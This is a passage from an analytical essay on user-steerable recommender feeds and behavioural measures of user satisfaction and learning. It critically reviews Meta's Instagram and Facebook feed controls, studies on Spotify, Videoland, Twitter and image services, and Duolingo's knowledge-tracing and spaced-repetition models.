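The first row is a small example of the inversion problem. Step 2 had found real activity behind these interests, and the users agreed that they had watched the videos, but the conclusion was still wrong. Letting the user delete the entry can fix this error, but searching the history more carefully can't.

Guo and colleagues compared the profiles with longer reference lists written by a language model. Requiring three matches raised the share of profile interests that appeared in the reference list from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of reference interests that appeared in the profile from 46.2% to 28.7%. The designers accepted less complete profiles because they wanted few mistakes on the screen.

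People may also want less of an interest that the system has identified accurately. Ana would have to agree that "stand-up comedy" is one of her interests, even on a Sunday when she wishes she watched less of it. The 88.5% shows that the system describes people's tastes well, which is useful, but not that people endorse a feed built on those tastes.

### Did adding an interest change the feed?

Among users who watched more than ten videos after adding new interests, an average of 79.6% of those interests led to at least one matching video later the same day. For 82.6% of eligible users with a stated interest, matching videos made up at least 5% of their recommendations. Guo and colleagues checked the matches by running a separate AI model on a sample of the videos, and it classified 87.2% of the impressions as on topic. The snowboarding mix-up was therefore probably not an isolated error,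 though most matches are better.

The 79.6% includes some videos that would have appeared without the request, so it doesn't measure steerability. A randomized removal test deals with this problem. Meta assigned Instagram users to five versions of the system. The first was complete, and each one after it lacked one more part.

| Part removed, in this order | Fall in the share of new interests with a matching video the same day |
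|---|---|
| Bonus in the ranking score | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top places | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted topics | no measurable change |
| Dedicated search for candidates | 13.7 points |
| All of them | 33.5 points |

Subtracting the 33.5 points from the 79.6% suggests that roughly 46% of new interests would have got a matching video anyway. This is only an estimate, because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition, but Guo and colleagues confirm that the share was substantial. Many people probably add topics they already watch. For somebody like Ana, whose history contains none of the topic, the difference could well be larger than 33.5 points.

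This is the best evidence so far that a written instruction can change a feed at scale. It also supports the earlier argument that a recommender has to use a request in retrieval as well as in ranking, since the dedicated search made the largest difference. However, the measured effect of each part depends on the order in which the parts were removed. Reserved places help little if the system has found nothing to put in them, so removing the search first would have made them look less important.

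Requests to see less of a topic are harder to judge. Instagram already filtered out videos on topics users had rejected, and in a separate randomized experiment Guo and colleagues also ranked similar videos lower. The share of rejected interests that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day and 24.0% lower after 28 days than with the filter alone. These are relative reductions, so without the underlying rates we can't tell whether someone who rejects comedy will still see it once a month or every evening.

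### More likes, less viewing time

Guo and colleagues also compared how people reacted to Reels videos that matched a stated interest with how they reacted to their other Reels recommendations. People liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. They pressed positive feedback controls 6.44 times for every negative press on matching videos, compared with 2.95 times on the others. But the share of videos they skipped within three seconds was 1.6 percentage points higher for matching videos, and they spent 10% less time on each.

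This comparison is not randomized. The same people saw both kinds of video, but the videos differed in many ways besides matching a request. The matching ones may have been shorter, for example. Some of them were shown because of a bonus or a reserved place, so their ordinary scores were lower. And somebody who has just asked for painting videos may press "like" on one to confirm the request, whatever she thinks of the video.

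Still, the pattern resembles the result of Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, where people were less inclined to read the article that fitted their ideals but felt better off after reading it. Likes and viewing time can't show whether Instagram's users felt the same, and a platform that rewarded only viewing time would have reason to honour fewer requests.

The matching videos did better when compared with videos that people opened through Instagram's search. They drew 1.9 times as many likes per view and 26% more viewing time, and people skipped fewer of them. That comparison isn't randomized either, and people often glance at several search results before settling on one.

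### Shape Your Feed

*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system Meta presented at RecSys, the main academic conference on recommenders. People can give it instructions by tapping a suggested reason under a post, typing into a settings page, or talking to Meta's AI assistant. The system closely resembles what Facebook launched two weeks after the conference, although the paper refers only to a "host app".

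A language model turns these instructions into a written profile of what the user wants and doesn't want. It merges repeated wishes, strengthens ones that recur, and removes contradictions. If the profile gains a new interest, the system searches for suitable posts in the background and adds some of them to the ordinary candidates. A second, smaller language model then reads the profile and the whole list of candidates, and gives each post a fit score that is positive for wanted topics and negative for unwanted ones. Posts below a threshold disappear. The system ranks the others by

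$$s_{\text{final}}=\alpha\cdot \text{fit}+(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{predicted engagement}.$$

This is nearly the same formula as CTRL-Rec's, with $\alpha$ as the weight on the request. The main difference is that CTRL-Rec ran its language model in advance, during training, while Meta runs one every time it builds a feed. This is practical because Meta's model is small and scores all the candidates in one pass, which takes about a third of a second and mostly overlaps with other work.

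Xu and colleagues report that the small model correctly classified 98.85% of the posts in a test set labelled by larger language models. It correctly classified 99.4% of the posts that didn't match the user's profile, but only 79.4% of those that did. These three figures imply that roughly 3% of the posts matched, so a program that rejected every post would have scored about 97%. The results on 1,029 examples labelled by people are more informative. The model found about three quarters of the matching posts, and about three quarters of the posts it picked were real matches.

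Meta's ordinary models predict how likely a user is to press "Show less" on a post, and the same table reports those predictions. At the 90th percentile, the prediction barely differed between posts that matched people's stated wishes (0.208) and posts that didn't (0.199). Predictions of "Show more" differed somewhat more, at 0.289 and 0.212, although Xu and colleagues treat that gap as negligible too. So the profiles contained information that the platform's predictions largely didn't capture.

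### What the A/B test tested

Xu and colleagues then ran an A/B test for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. Users could give only one of the three kinds of instruction, by choosing from suggested reasons under a post. The control group chose from fixed reasons such as "spam". A second group also saw reasons that a language model had written for that post, such as its subtopic or style, and the new ranking system acted on their choices. A third group got the new reasons without the new ranking system, to separate the effects of the two changes.

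| Change from the ordinary feed | New reasons only | New reasons and new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on the controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74% |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16% |

All four changes in the last column are statistically significant, but in the middle column only the increase in taps is. Better buttons therefore collected more feedback, but the feed didn't improve significantly until the ranking used that feedback. The drop in dislikes can't be explained by people tapping the new reasons instead of "dislike", because the group with only the new reasons could have done that too, and its dislikes barely changed.

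The effects are small. Dislikes fell by about 2.7%. Most people in the test probably never tapped a reason, in which case the effect on those who did would be larger than the average.

But users in this test only tapped phrases the model had written, such as "fewer posts about celebrity weddings". A model that can act on its own phrases may still misinterpret what people write unprompted. CLEAR's removal test comes closer, since people can type their own interests on Instagram, but those are mostly names of topics. Neither paper reports a test at this scale of the longer and stranger requests from the last section, with their exclusions and conditions.

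Users did favor the suggested reasons, which received 76% of selections when shown beside the fixed ones with equal prominence. This fits the earlier idea that people find it easier to pick a ready-made phrase than to write one.

### What would become of Ana's sentence?

Suppose Ana types into Instagram that she wants to hold a conversation in Spanish by June and that she freezes when anyone answers. CLEAR parses what people type and stores it as an interest. The record includes the name of the interest, the activity that supports it, and whether she wants more or less of it, but has no place for a deadline, a level or an obstacle. CLEAR might store "Spanish conversation", which would already be better than a menu with "languages" on it, but it probably wouldn't store the fact that she freezes.

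The written profile in *Shape Your Feed* is text, so it could keep more of a user's sentence. But the model that reads the profile scores only how well a post fits her request, not whether the post helps her.

Meta's measures of success also concern content. Its engineers counted matching videos, likes, skips, dismissals and dislikes, and they don't claim to have measured anything more. Their controls let people say what they want to *see*, and the results are respectable by that standard.

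How long a request lasts matters too. Dear Algo is meant for passing wishes, such as Threads' examples of following a live basketball game or avoiding a television series that the user hasn't caught up on. Its requests last three days, which is about right for those. If Ana used it from the beginning of February to the end of May, she would have to post her request 40 times. Instagram and topic menus have the opposite problem, because an added interest stays until the user removes it. A goal needs an end date, or at least a prompt in June asking Ana how the conversation went.

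### How many people will write anything?

CLEAR's percentages cover only people who had stated an interest, so they don't measure how common such people are. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect people who rarely use the controls to get the ordinary ranking most of the time, and they suggest that the system could ask for preferences when a user's circumstances seem to be changing. Asking Ana in the week she signed up for a language class might work well, but it might also feel like surveillance.

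Social Media Today argues that low use hardly matters to the companies, because they benefit from the reassurance a control gives people, even those who never open it. The article is commentary and gives no usage figures, but its argument fits the low use of older controls and the illusion of control that Vaccaro found. The removal test on Instagram partly answers this suspicion, because it shows that the control has a real effect for people who add an interest.

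Outsiders could test these controls with the method Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok, which copies one account's history to several others. They could type "Spanish" on one copy, press "Interested" on a Spanish video on a second, and do neither on a third. Counting the Spanish videos in each feed for a month would show how much more a typed request changes the feed than the button does, and whether the effect lasts.

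### Who else learns about the goal?

People reveal more about themselves when they state a goal than when they state a taste. An interest in running is fairly harmless to share, but "I want to lose weight before the wedding", "I need to get out of debt" and "help me stop betting" all describe weaknesses that would be valuable to advertisers. A platform might have guessed these weaknesses from a user's clicks, but it can be sure of them once the user writes them down.

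Dear Algo makes the problem worse because the requests are public. Kumari (2026), in *Threads introduces 'Dear Algo' AI feature to personalise feed*, notes that some people may be uneasy about this. Asking publicly for posts about podcasts is fine, but someone who wants fewer betting posts would have to ask where friends, colleagues and bookmakers can see the request.

Meta's own use of the requests is less clear. PPC Land pointed out that when Dear Algo launched, the company didn't say whether requests would feed into long-term profiles or ad targeting. *Hate your Facebook feed?* (2026), a column in The Blaze, tells readers that the interests they list on Facebook will also show Meta which advertisements they are likely to click. That would be unsurprising, but it is a guess, since the column cites nothing from Meta to support it.

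In CLEAR, one user's interests, edits and supporting activity never enter another user's record. This protects Ana from other users but doesn't limit what Meta does with her record. Xu and colleagues describe passing users' requests back to the main ranking models, so a request typed into one box can influence recommendations well beyond it. Some of this sharing is necessary for a request to have any effect, but sharing it for advertising isn't. A promise to keep stated goals out of ad targeting would take nothing away from users and would make them more willing to write honestly about what they want.

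Meta's CLEAR also checks every interest people type for sensitivity and other policy problems, and shows an error message if the interest fails. This can stop someone from asking for content that promotes self-harm. It could also reject a request from someone who writes that she is recovering from an eating disorder, though she has as good a reason as anyone to want control over her feed.

### Whose interest does the control serve?

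Meta argues that written controls improve recommendations. It says its ranking systems already infer a good deal from behaviour, and that language models can now add the context and intent behind a request. Chris Cox, a Meta executive, called the Instagram launch a big step towards a more controllable experience, as quoted in Social Media Today's *Meta Launches Reels Algorithm Controls to US Users*. Meta's argument is plausible, because a company that learns about a new interest on the day it begins, instead of weeks later, can please the user and keep her watching.

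The platform's interests and its users' conflict when granting a request reduces viewing time. Social Media Today suspects that Dear Algo requests expire after three days because Meta would rather have people return to its own recommendations, which keep them in the app for longer. Threads' explanation about passing moments is at least as plausible, and Instagram's permanent edits count against the suspicion. So does CLEAR, parts of which have been running for over a year. Meta reserves top places for requested videos even though people spend 10% less time on each of them. Total time in the app may not have fallen, though, and neither paper reports it.

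Users can't ask for everything. When Engadget's reporter tried to add "ads" to the topics to see less of on Instagram, an error message appeared saying there were no results. Instagram accepted "sponsored content", so the error may have come from a clumsy topic search rather than a policy. Either way, a setting for recommended posts wouldn't necessarily change the number of ads between them.

Meta also still decides how to balance a request against everything else. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, notes that Facebook users can influence recommendations but the company's ranking still determines what appears. In *Shape Your Feed*, the number $\alpha$ sets that balance, and Xu and colleagues include an engagement term to preserve the feed's baseline engagement. If Meta halved $\alpha$, Ana's settings page would look the same, with Spanish still on the list. On Instagram, she could at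 least count the labels on the posts in her feed and notice that there were fewer.

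## Can a product tell from behaviour whether it has helped?

Meta's measures don't show whether Ana's Spanish got any better. She is unlikely to tell a video app about her progress, so the app would mostly have to infer from her behaviour whether it helped.

A product has to infer both what a user wants and whether she got it, and it can get one right and the other wrong. A visitor to a job site almost certainly wants a job, but the site may have no record of whether he found one. A video site has a record that Ana played a Spanish lesson to the end, but the record doesn't show whether she was studying or had fallen asleep.

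### Where success happens

A signal of success is only useful if the product can record it and can tell which item deserves the credit. It also has to keep its meaning once the product starts optimizing for it. Here is how four outcomes fare:

| Outcome | What the product can record | Which item gets the credit | What optimizing for the signal might favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hire through a job site | Applications, but the hire only if somebody reports it | The advertisement that the person answered | Applicants who would have found work anyway |
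| A date arranged through an app | Messages, but not the date | The match | Pairs who will meet once, over pairs who suit each other |
| A recipe cooked | Saves, and how long the page stays open | The recipe, unless the cook combined several | Quick dishes that people already know |
| A film enjoyed | Viewing, but not enjoyment | The film | Films that are hard to stop watching |

When the outcome happens outside the product, the product can ask users about it. The dating app Hinge does this with a feature called "We Met", which asks users whether they went on a date with a match. Their answers are much better evidence than a count of messages, but only some users will answer, and going on one date doesn't mean they have found the relationship that many of them want.

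A user who has found a job or a partner also has little reason to open the app again, so a product that measured success by return visits would count its best results as failures.

Ana's conversation in June is a harder case than any of these, because it happens outside the app and any of hundreds of videos might have contributed to it.

### The same action under different goals

Suppose that 60% of visits to a cookery site succeed. Some visitors are looking something up, such as how long to boil an egg, and others are browsing for dinner ideas. Among people looking something up, 80% of successful visits are short, compared with 30% of failed ones. Among people browsing, 10% of successful visits and 70% of failed ones are short. If $s_g$ and $f_g$ are the shares of successful and failed visits that are short for people with goal $g$, Bayes' rule gives

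$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{short},g)=\frac{0.6\,s_g}{0.6\,s_g+0.4\,f_g}.$$

For people looking something up, this is 0.48/0.60, or 80%. For people browsing, it is 0.06/0.34, or about 18%. A short visit therefore suggests that the product helped if the person was looking something up, but that it didn't if they were browsing.

If the site has equal numbers of both and doesn't distinguish between them, it will find that 57% of short visits succeed. That is so close to 60% that its analysts might conclude that visit length doesn't matter, although it matters a great deal in both groups. More data would make the 57% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this mistake.

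*Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke, 2023) gives a realistic example from video streaming. Someone plays a few trailers and leaves without starting a film. This looks like a failed visit, but the person may have been choosing something to watch with the family that evening.

### Guessing the goal

Some goals show up quickly in behaviour. Bénédict and colleagues report that a study at Pinterest by Cheng, Lo and Leskovec (2017) found that a simple statistical model could predict a user's intent early in a session. *IntentRec* (2024) uses Netflix data to predict the intent of a session, and feeds that prediction into a model of what the person will watch next. But these intents, such as continuing a series or finding something new, last for an evening, while Ana's goal lasts for months.

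Google has tried to describe people's longer-term interests in words. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a video platform with billions of users. The system sorts a person's viewing history into groups of related videos and gives a language model a few titles from each. The model names the interest behind each group and suggests related new topics. Sorting the videos first makes the names more specific. From one person's unsorted titles, a model produced only "bengali tv shows", but from the sorted ones it named particular series. One of the sorting methods the researchers tried came from an earlier Google paper, *Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys* (2023).

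In a survey of thousands of users in the United States, over 80% said the label summarized a group of their videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. In a second survey, 57% preferred these descriptions to topics taken from a database, and another 20% thought the two were equally good. Some users still complained, much as Instagram's users did, that some interests were out of date and others were based on a few stray views.

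The researchers then tested the system on live traffic for more than 30 days. It raised viewing time by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Both effects are statistically significant and may be worth having on a platform of that size. Wang and colleagues call them gains in "viewer value", but they measured engagement. They also report that people who watched a video recommended through a persona came back more often. That comparison isn't randomized, and people who watch more of what they are offered probably return more anyway.

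Videos from the new topics got 41% fewer impressions than videos from the summarized interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking models have trouble promoting unfamiliar content. That may be so, but people would also watch these videos more often if the ranking let through only the most promising ones.

A persona describes interests, and the same interest can serve several goals. If Ana watches ten videos of beginners' conversations in Spanish, a good model will write "Spanish conversation for beginners". It would write the same label for a teacher collecting class material or a father helping with homework. A larger model might write a better label, but nothing in the viewing history distinguishes these people. The product could resolve most of the ambiguity by asking "Are you learning Spanish yourself?", which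 a user can answer with one tap.

Personas can also help to judge recommendations. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Fabbri, Penha and others that used written profiles to check existing podcast recommendations. The study had 47 users and checked whether a podcast suited the listener, not whether it helped them.

### Asking about intent and satisfaction together

Developers who know a user's goal still have to interpret the user's behaviour. One way to learn how is to ask a small number of people what they came for and how satisfied they are, then compare their answers with what they did.

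In *Jointly Leveraging Intent and Interaction Signals to Predict User Satisfaction* (2019), Mehrotra, Lalmas and colleagues studied whether knowing why people opened Spotify's home page helped predict their satisfaction. They interviewed twelve users about their reasons, then surveyed a much larger group inside the app. The intents included finding background music, saving music for later and exploring an artist more deeply. Behaviour and intent together predicted satisfaction better than behaviour alone.

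Bénédict and colleagues repeated the study on Videoland, a Dutch video service with about a million users, and got 2,632 complete answers. Their main model is a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{satisfied})}{1-P(\text{satisfied})}=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j b_j+\sum_k\gamma_k d_k.$$

Each $b_j$ is a behaviour, such as the number of trailers played. Each $d_k$ is 1 if the user has intent $k$ and 0 otherwise. The model estimates the weights $\beta_j$ and $\gamma_k$ from the survey.

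This formula allows average satisfaction to differ between intents, but it gives each behaviour the same weight whatever the user's intent. In the cookery example, a short visit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 for people looking something up and divides them by 7 for people browsing. A single $\beta_j$ cannot represent both effects. Both studies also fitted a separate regression for each intent, which allows the weights to differ. On Videoland the separate models did no better overall, perhaps because some intents had only a few hundred answers.

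The results were weaker than Spotify's. The regression was 81% accurate at predicting who would give a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, with or without intent, because it predicted such a score for almost everyone and 81% of users gave one. The only clear benefit of knowing the intent was in identifying the most dissatisfied users. That could still be useful, since those are the users a service most needs to notice.

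Behaviour differed by intent. People looking for something new on Videoland played many trailers. At Spotify, people who wanted to discover new music played fewer songs and listened for less time. A system that rewarded listening time would therefore have treated these users as unhappy, even if they were satisfied.

Videoland's survey had problems. It asked people how happy they were with the home page after they had spent seven seconds on it, so most hadn't yet watched anything. Only 3% of people responded. Those who reached the second question, which mentioned adding to a watchlist as a possible intent, bookmarked three times as many items per session as users in general. Perhaps people who bookmark a lot are more likely to answer surveys, or the question reminded them that the button existed.

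Habit is a harder problem for this method. Suppose Ana opens the app every night, watches comedy for an hour and regrets it in the morning. If a survey appeared at eleven at night, she might well choose "continue watching" and a smiling face, and the model would learn to treat an hour of comedy as a sign of satisfaction. It might learn the opposite if the same survey appeared at breakfast.

### Using one clear signal to interpret the rest

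Surveys are expensive and few people answer them. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) instead use an "anchor", a single button whose meaning they think they know. They applied this to notifications in which Twitter recommended tweets to its users, with "See less often" as the anchor.

Their model gives each notification a hidden value $V$, which is 1 if the user values it and 0 if not. They assume that nobody presses the button on a notification they value. They also assume that a press is the last thing a user does with a notification, and that once she has pressed the button, her earlier actions provide no further information about $V$.

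A simplified version shows how this works. Let $a$ be the chance that a user presses the button on a notification she doesn't value. If $a$ is the same whatever else she does, then for any other behaviour $B$, such as a reply,

$$P(V=1\mid B)=1-\frac{P(\text{press}\mid B)}{a}.$$

Suppose half of all notifications are worthless and people press the button on 1% of the total. Then $a$ is 2%. If they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, the chance that they value one of those is 1 − 0.2/2, or 90%.

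But people often open a notification to see what it is before they reject it. If they press the button on 3% of the ones they click, the formula gives 1 − 3/2, an impossible probability of −50%. Nearly all the estimates from the researchers' simplest model were below zero in this way. Their full model lets the rate of presses depend on whether the user clicked or opened the notification. If people press the button on 8% of the worthless notifications that they click, the estimate becomes 1 − 3/8, or 62.5%, which is a valid probability.

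To estimate such rates, the researchers compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that none of the random ones had value and that half of the chosen ones did. These are strong assumptions, and the researchers call this step a heuristic.

With three days of data, the full model produced these estimates, starting from 50% for a notification about which nothing else is known:

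| What the user did | Estimated chance that she valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked it in the notifications tab | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Followed the link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |

The model also learned from combinations of signals. If someone opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the estimate was 91%. If they clicked it while already in the app, the estimate after a long stay was only 64%, since they might have stayed anyway. A weighted sum of separate signals can't capture this interaction.

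Milli, Belli and Hardt checked the order of the estimates and found it sensible. They did not compare the estimates with users' survey answers, though they list this among the checks that such a measure needs. The 93% for replies is somewhat doubtful because, as the paper points out, people reply to things that make them angry. Someone who enjoys an argument may reply to a tweet she hates and never press "See less often".

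Ana's comedy habit would also get a high score. She watches to the end and doesn't press the button, so the model would infer that she values the clips. The anchor determines what "value" means, and here it means roughly that the user didn't ask for less. A better anchor might be her saying the next morning that she was glad she had watched. The method allows a positive anchor like this, but few signals are clear enough. The researchers rejected Twitter's "favourite" button because people also used it to bookmark tweets or to end a conversation.

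### Learning what each user's signals mean

An anchor has the same meaning for everyone, but people use buttons differently. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. A click is weak evidence of interest if the person clicks on everything.

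Interaction-grounded learning means learning from people's reactions without being told which reactions are good. Maghakian and colleagues first try to guess which item a user saw from how she reacted. If she ignores nearly everything, knowing that she ignored an item is little help in guessing which one it was. A reaction she reserves for certain items is much more useful.

Suppose the app shows Ana ten videos equally often, so each has a 10% chance of being the one on her screen. She saves one, a recorded dialogue. If the model, from the save alone, estimates a 35% chance that the video was the dialogue, saving probably means something to her. A reaction counts as more than indifference when it more than doubles the probability the model gives to the item that was actually shown.

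The factor of two comes from an assumption that users are indifferent more than half of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{item}\mid\text{indifferent})=\frac{P(\text{indifferent}\mid\text{item})\,P(\text{item})}{P(\text{indifferent})}\le 2\,P(\text{item}),$$

because the probability on top is at most 1 and the one below is more than ½. Indifference therefore can't more than double the probability of any item.

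A strong reaction may still be a bad one. The first version of the model had only two hidden states, satisfied and not satisfied, and it sometimes maximized reactions that were obviously negative. A later version added a third state to separate dissatisfaction from indifference, and used a definitely negative signal, such as a dislike, to identify which strong reactions were bad.

They tested the method on a commercial service that recommends images to hundreds of millions of people. The two-state version drew 34% more dislikes than a reward formula that engineers had tuned by hand. The three-state version showed no statistically significant difference from that formula in clicks, likes or dislikes. They write in the discussion that it "outperforms" the formula, but their figures don't support this. Still, matching years of hand-tuning automatically would be useful, and in a separate comparison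 the three-state version drew clearly fewer dislikes than a system that maximized clicks.

They also simulated readers of five news outlets on Facebook. A system that maximized comments raised dissatisfaction for three of the five groups, while their own system did about equally well for all five. But they estimated satisfaction from the readers' Facebook reactions, so the result mainly shows that the method works when its assumptions are roughly right.

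The most doubtful of these assumptions is that each person expresses satisfaction in the same way for everything she sees. Ana might show that she wants a Spanish lesson by saving it, but show that she wants a comedy clip by watching it to the end. The assumption also fails on the cookery site if the same person sometimes looks things up and sometimes browses. A product could give the model each person's current goal, but it would have to infer that goal first.

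The method would also count compulsive viewing as satisfaction. If Ana reliably finishes comedy clips and skips most other things, finishing a clip is a strong reaction, and the model would count it as a good one unless she registers a dislike.

### Coming back

Ana's behaviour over several weeks might show whether the app has helped her, even though a single evening's behaviour can't. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people keep returning to a product that is worth their time, while the pull of moreish content wears off quickly. Its model estimates how often the two-part user described earlier opens the app.

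Each visit temporarily raises the rate at which she comes back, and the model splits this rise into two parts. At time $t$, the rate is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\left[\alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1e^{-\beta_1(t-t')}+\alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and the sum runs over her past visits. A visit at time $t'$ triggers an average of $\alpha_1(t')$ further visits through impulse and $\alpha_2(t')$ through lasting value, both of which depend on what she saw. The two effects fade at rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster, so $\beta_1$ is larger.

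The paper's simulations use $\beta_1=4$ and $\beta_2=1$. If time is measured in days and one visit has $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=0.4$, then immediately after the visit impulse adds 1.6 visits a day to Ana's rate and value adds 0.4. The two are equal after about eleven hours. A day after the visit, impulse adds 0.03 and value adds 0.15. If comedy evenings bring her back within the hour and Spanish evenings bring her back the next day, the model can separate impulse from value, and the platform can rank by value.

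Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both parts if the parts fade at different rates and some other conditions hold. One is that the items in a session don't depend on when the user visited before. This is hard to meet on a platform that chooses videos based on what the user did on earlier visits.

The experiments used only simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. When value and impulse pointed in slightly opposite directions, ranking by engagement achieved little more than half of the possible value, while ranking by estimated value achieved nearly all of it. When value and impulse faded at the same rate, the model could no longer separate them. That experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from one simulated user. Ana would need 280 years to produce that much data at ten visits a day. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave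 alike, which would make the method more practical but less personal.

The equation only separates what fades quickly from what fades slowly, and the researchers label the slower part value. If Ana has opened the app at eleven every night for two years, her habit may fade very slowly, and the model would then count it as value. The researchers acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, in which visits may have little to do with how good the last one was. They cite evidence that value and long-term retention are correlated, and expect the method to point in the right direction on average. That may be true of most users, but it does little to help those with a compulsion.

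Ana's answer at breakfast, or a time limit she sets in advance, would be better evidence because neither is part of the habit. If she regularly set a limit of twenty minutes and then stayed for an hour, her return the next night would be poor evidence that the hour had been worth it. Neither her answer nor the limit would show whether her Spanish had improved. To find that out, the app would have to give her a task in Spanish that she could get wrong.

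## Do correct answers in a learning app show that the learner is reaching the goal?

Learning apps regularly give people tasks with answers that can be checked right away. Suppose an app asks Ana to translate "The train leaves at nine" into Spanish. Within seconds it has a record of whether she succeeded, and it can ask her again next week. Her purpose is also fairly clear, because most people who open a Spanish course want to learn Spanish.

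A learning app should be able to tell from behaviour whether it is helping, if any product can, but a correct answer shows only that Ana got one question right on one evening. She may have guessed. If she did know the answer, she may forget it by Friday, or remember it and still freeze when a ticket clerk speaks to her.

### Did Ana know the answer or guess it?

A common way to allow for guessing is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, according to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022). The method treats each skill, such as forming the past tense of regular verbs, as something a learner either has or hasn't learned. The app can't observe which, so it calculates a probability and revises it after every answer. *pyBKT* (2021) describes software that estimates the necessary numbers from past learners' answers. There are four of them:

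| Parameter | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Chance that Ana knew the skill before the first question | 0.30 |
| Slip | Chance that she answers wrongly although she knows it | 0.10 |
| Guess | Chance that she answers correctly although she doesn't | 0.25 |
| Learning rate | Chance that she learns the skill at each question, if she hadn't before | 0.10 |

Write $P(L)$ for the current probability that she has learned the skill, $S$ for slip and $G$ for guess. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives the formula in *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024):

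$$P(L\mid\text{correct})=\frac{P(L)(1-S)}{P(L)(1-S)+(1-P(L))\,G}.$$

For Ana that is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.175), or about 0.61. She may also have learned something from the question itself, so the app adds a tenth of the remaining 0.39, raising the estimate to about 0.65. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to about 0.15.

A guess rate of 0.25 suits a question with four options. With two options, the guess rate would be 0.50, and the same correct answer would raise the estimate only to about 0.49. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains that tutoring software uses these estimates to decide when a learner can move on to the next skill. If the app moves on once the estimate passes 0.95, Ana needs three correct answers in a row on four-option questions, or six on two-option questions.

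This correction works only if the guess rate is right. Suppose the designers switch to two-option questions but leave the rate at 0.25. Scores will rise even if nobody's Spanish improves. Someone who learns nothing and guesses every answer will get three in a row right one time in eight, instead of one time in 64, and the app will then record the skill as mastered.

Some evidence suggests that a model's estimates of learners' skills are related to how they perform outside practice. *Methods for Language Learning Assessment at Scale* (Portnoff, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of a learning game in which players with higher estimates for two skills also tended to score higher on a later test. Many players kept practising skills that the model counted as mastered, so learners' own sense of when to move on isn't always reliable.

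The standard method assumes that nobody forgets. If the estimate for Ana reached 0.97 in March and she then stopped practising, it would still be 0.97 in June. The version in *StanBKT* (2026) includes a fifth parameter, the chance of losing a skill between one question and the next.

### Will she remember it next week?

Duolingo, a popular language app, has a model built around forgetting. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, call it half-life regression. They assume that the chance $p$ of recalling a word halves over a fixed period:

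$$p=2^{-t/h}.$$

Here $t$ is the time since the learner last practised the word and $h$ is the half-life. If Ana's half-life for *billete* (ticket) is four days, she has an 84% chance of recalling it one day after practising it, 50% after four days and 25% after eight.

The model calculates the half-life from the learner's history with the word, as $h=2^{\Theta\cdot x}$, where $x$ lists things like how often she has got the word right and wrong, and $\Theta$ contains weights fitted to data. Duolingo's *How we learn how you learn* describes the company's earlier method, a version of the Leitner system for flashcards in which every correct answer doubles the half-life and every mistake halves it. The newer model replaces these fixed changes with ones estimated from data.

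Settles and Meeder compared the two methods on two weeks of Duolingo records covering 12.9 million sessions in which a learner practised a particular word. They fitted the model to 90% of the sessions and tested its predictions on the rest.

| Method | Average error in predicted recall | Chance of ranking a remembered word above a forgotten one |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life regression | 0.128 | 53.8% |
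| Leitner system | 0.235 | 54.2% |
| Predicting 85.9% for every word | 0.175 | – |

The new model cut the prediction error by 45% compared with the Leitner system. But the old system was a weak opponent, since simply predicting the average every time would have beaten it too. Against that simpler rule, the improvement was about 27%. And when it came to picking out which words people would forget, half-life regression was barely better than tossing a coin, and no better than the Leitner system. (The researchers point out that people recalled most words, which makes the forgotten ones hard to find.)

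Predicting recall also isn't the same as improving it. A model could predict with perfect accuracy that Ana will forget half of her vocabulary.

Duolingo then ran two experiments on its users, measuring daily retention, the share of people doing an activity who came back to do it again the next day. In the first, it randomly assigned just under a million learners to half-life regression or the Leitner system for six weeks. Retention for new lessons and for activity overall barely changed, while retention for practice of old material fell by 7.3%. Settles and Meeder thought this was probably good, because users had complained of practising only to keep the app's strength meters full. But the learners might also have been reviewing less than they needed to, and return rates can't show which explanation is right.

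The second experiment, which lasted two weeks and involved 3.3 million learners, compared half-life regression with a simpler version that had no separate weights for individual words. The simpler version raised overall daily retention by 12%. The paper's abstract attributes this 12% improvement in engagement to half-life regression, but both groups used a form of it. Neither experiment tested whether people remembered more.

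### Predicting the next answer

Duolingo's later system, Birdbrain, estimates how likely a learner is to get a particular exercise right. IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, an article by three people who worked on Birdbrain, describes two versions. The first, launched in 2020, gave each learner an ability and each exercise a difficulty. In a simple model of this kind,

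$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}},$$

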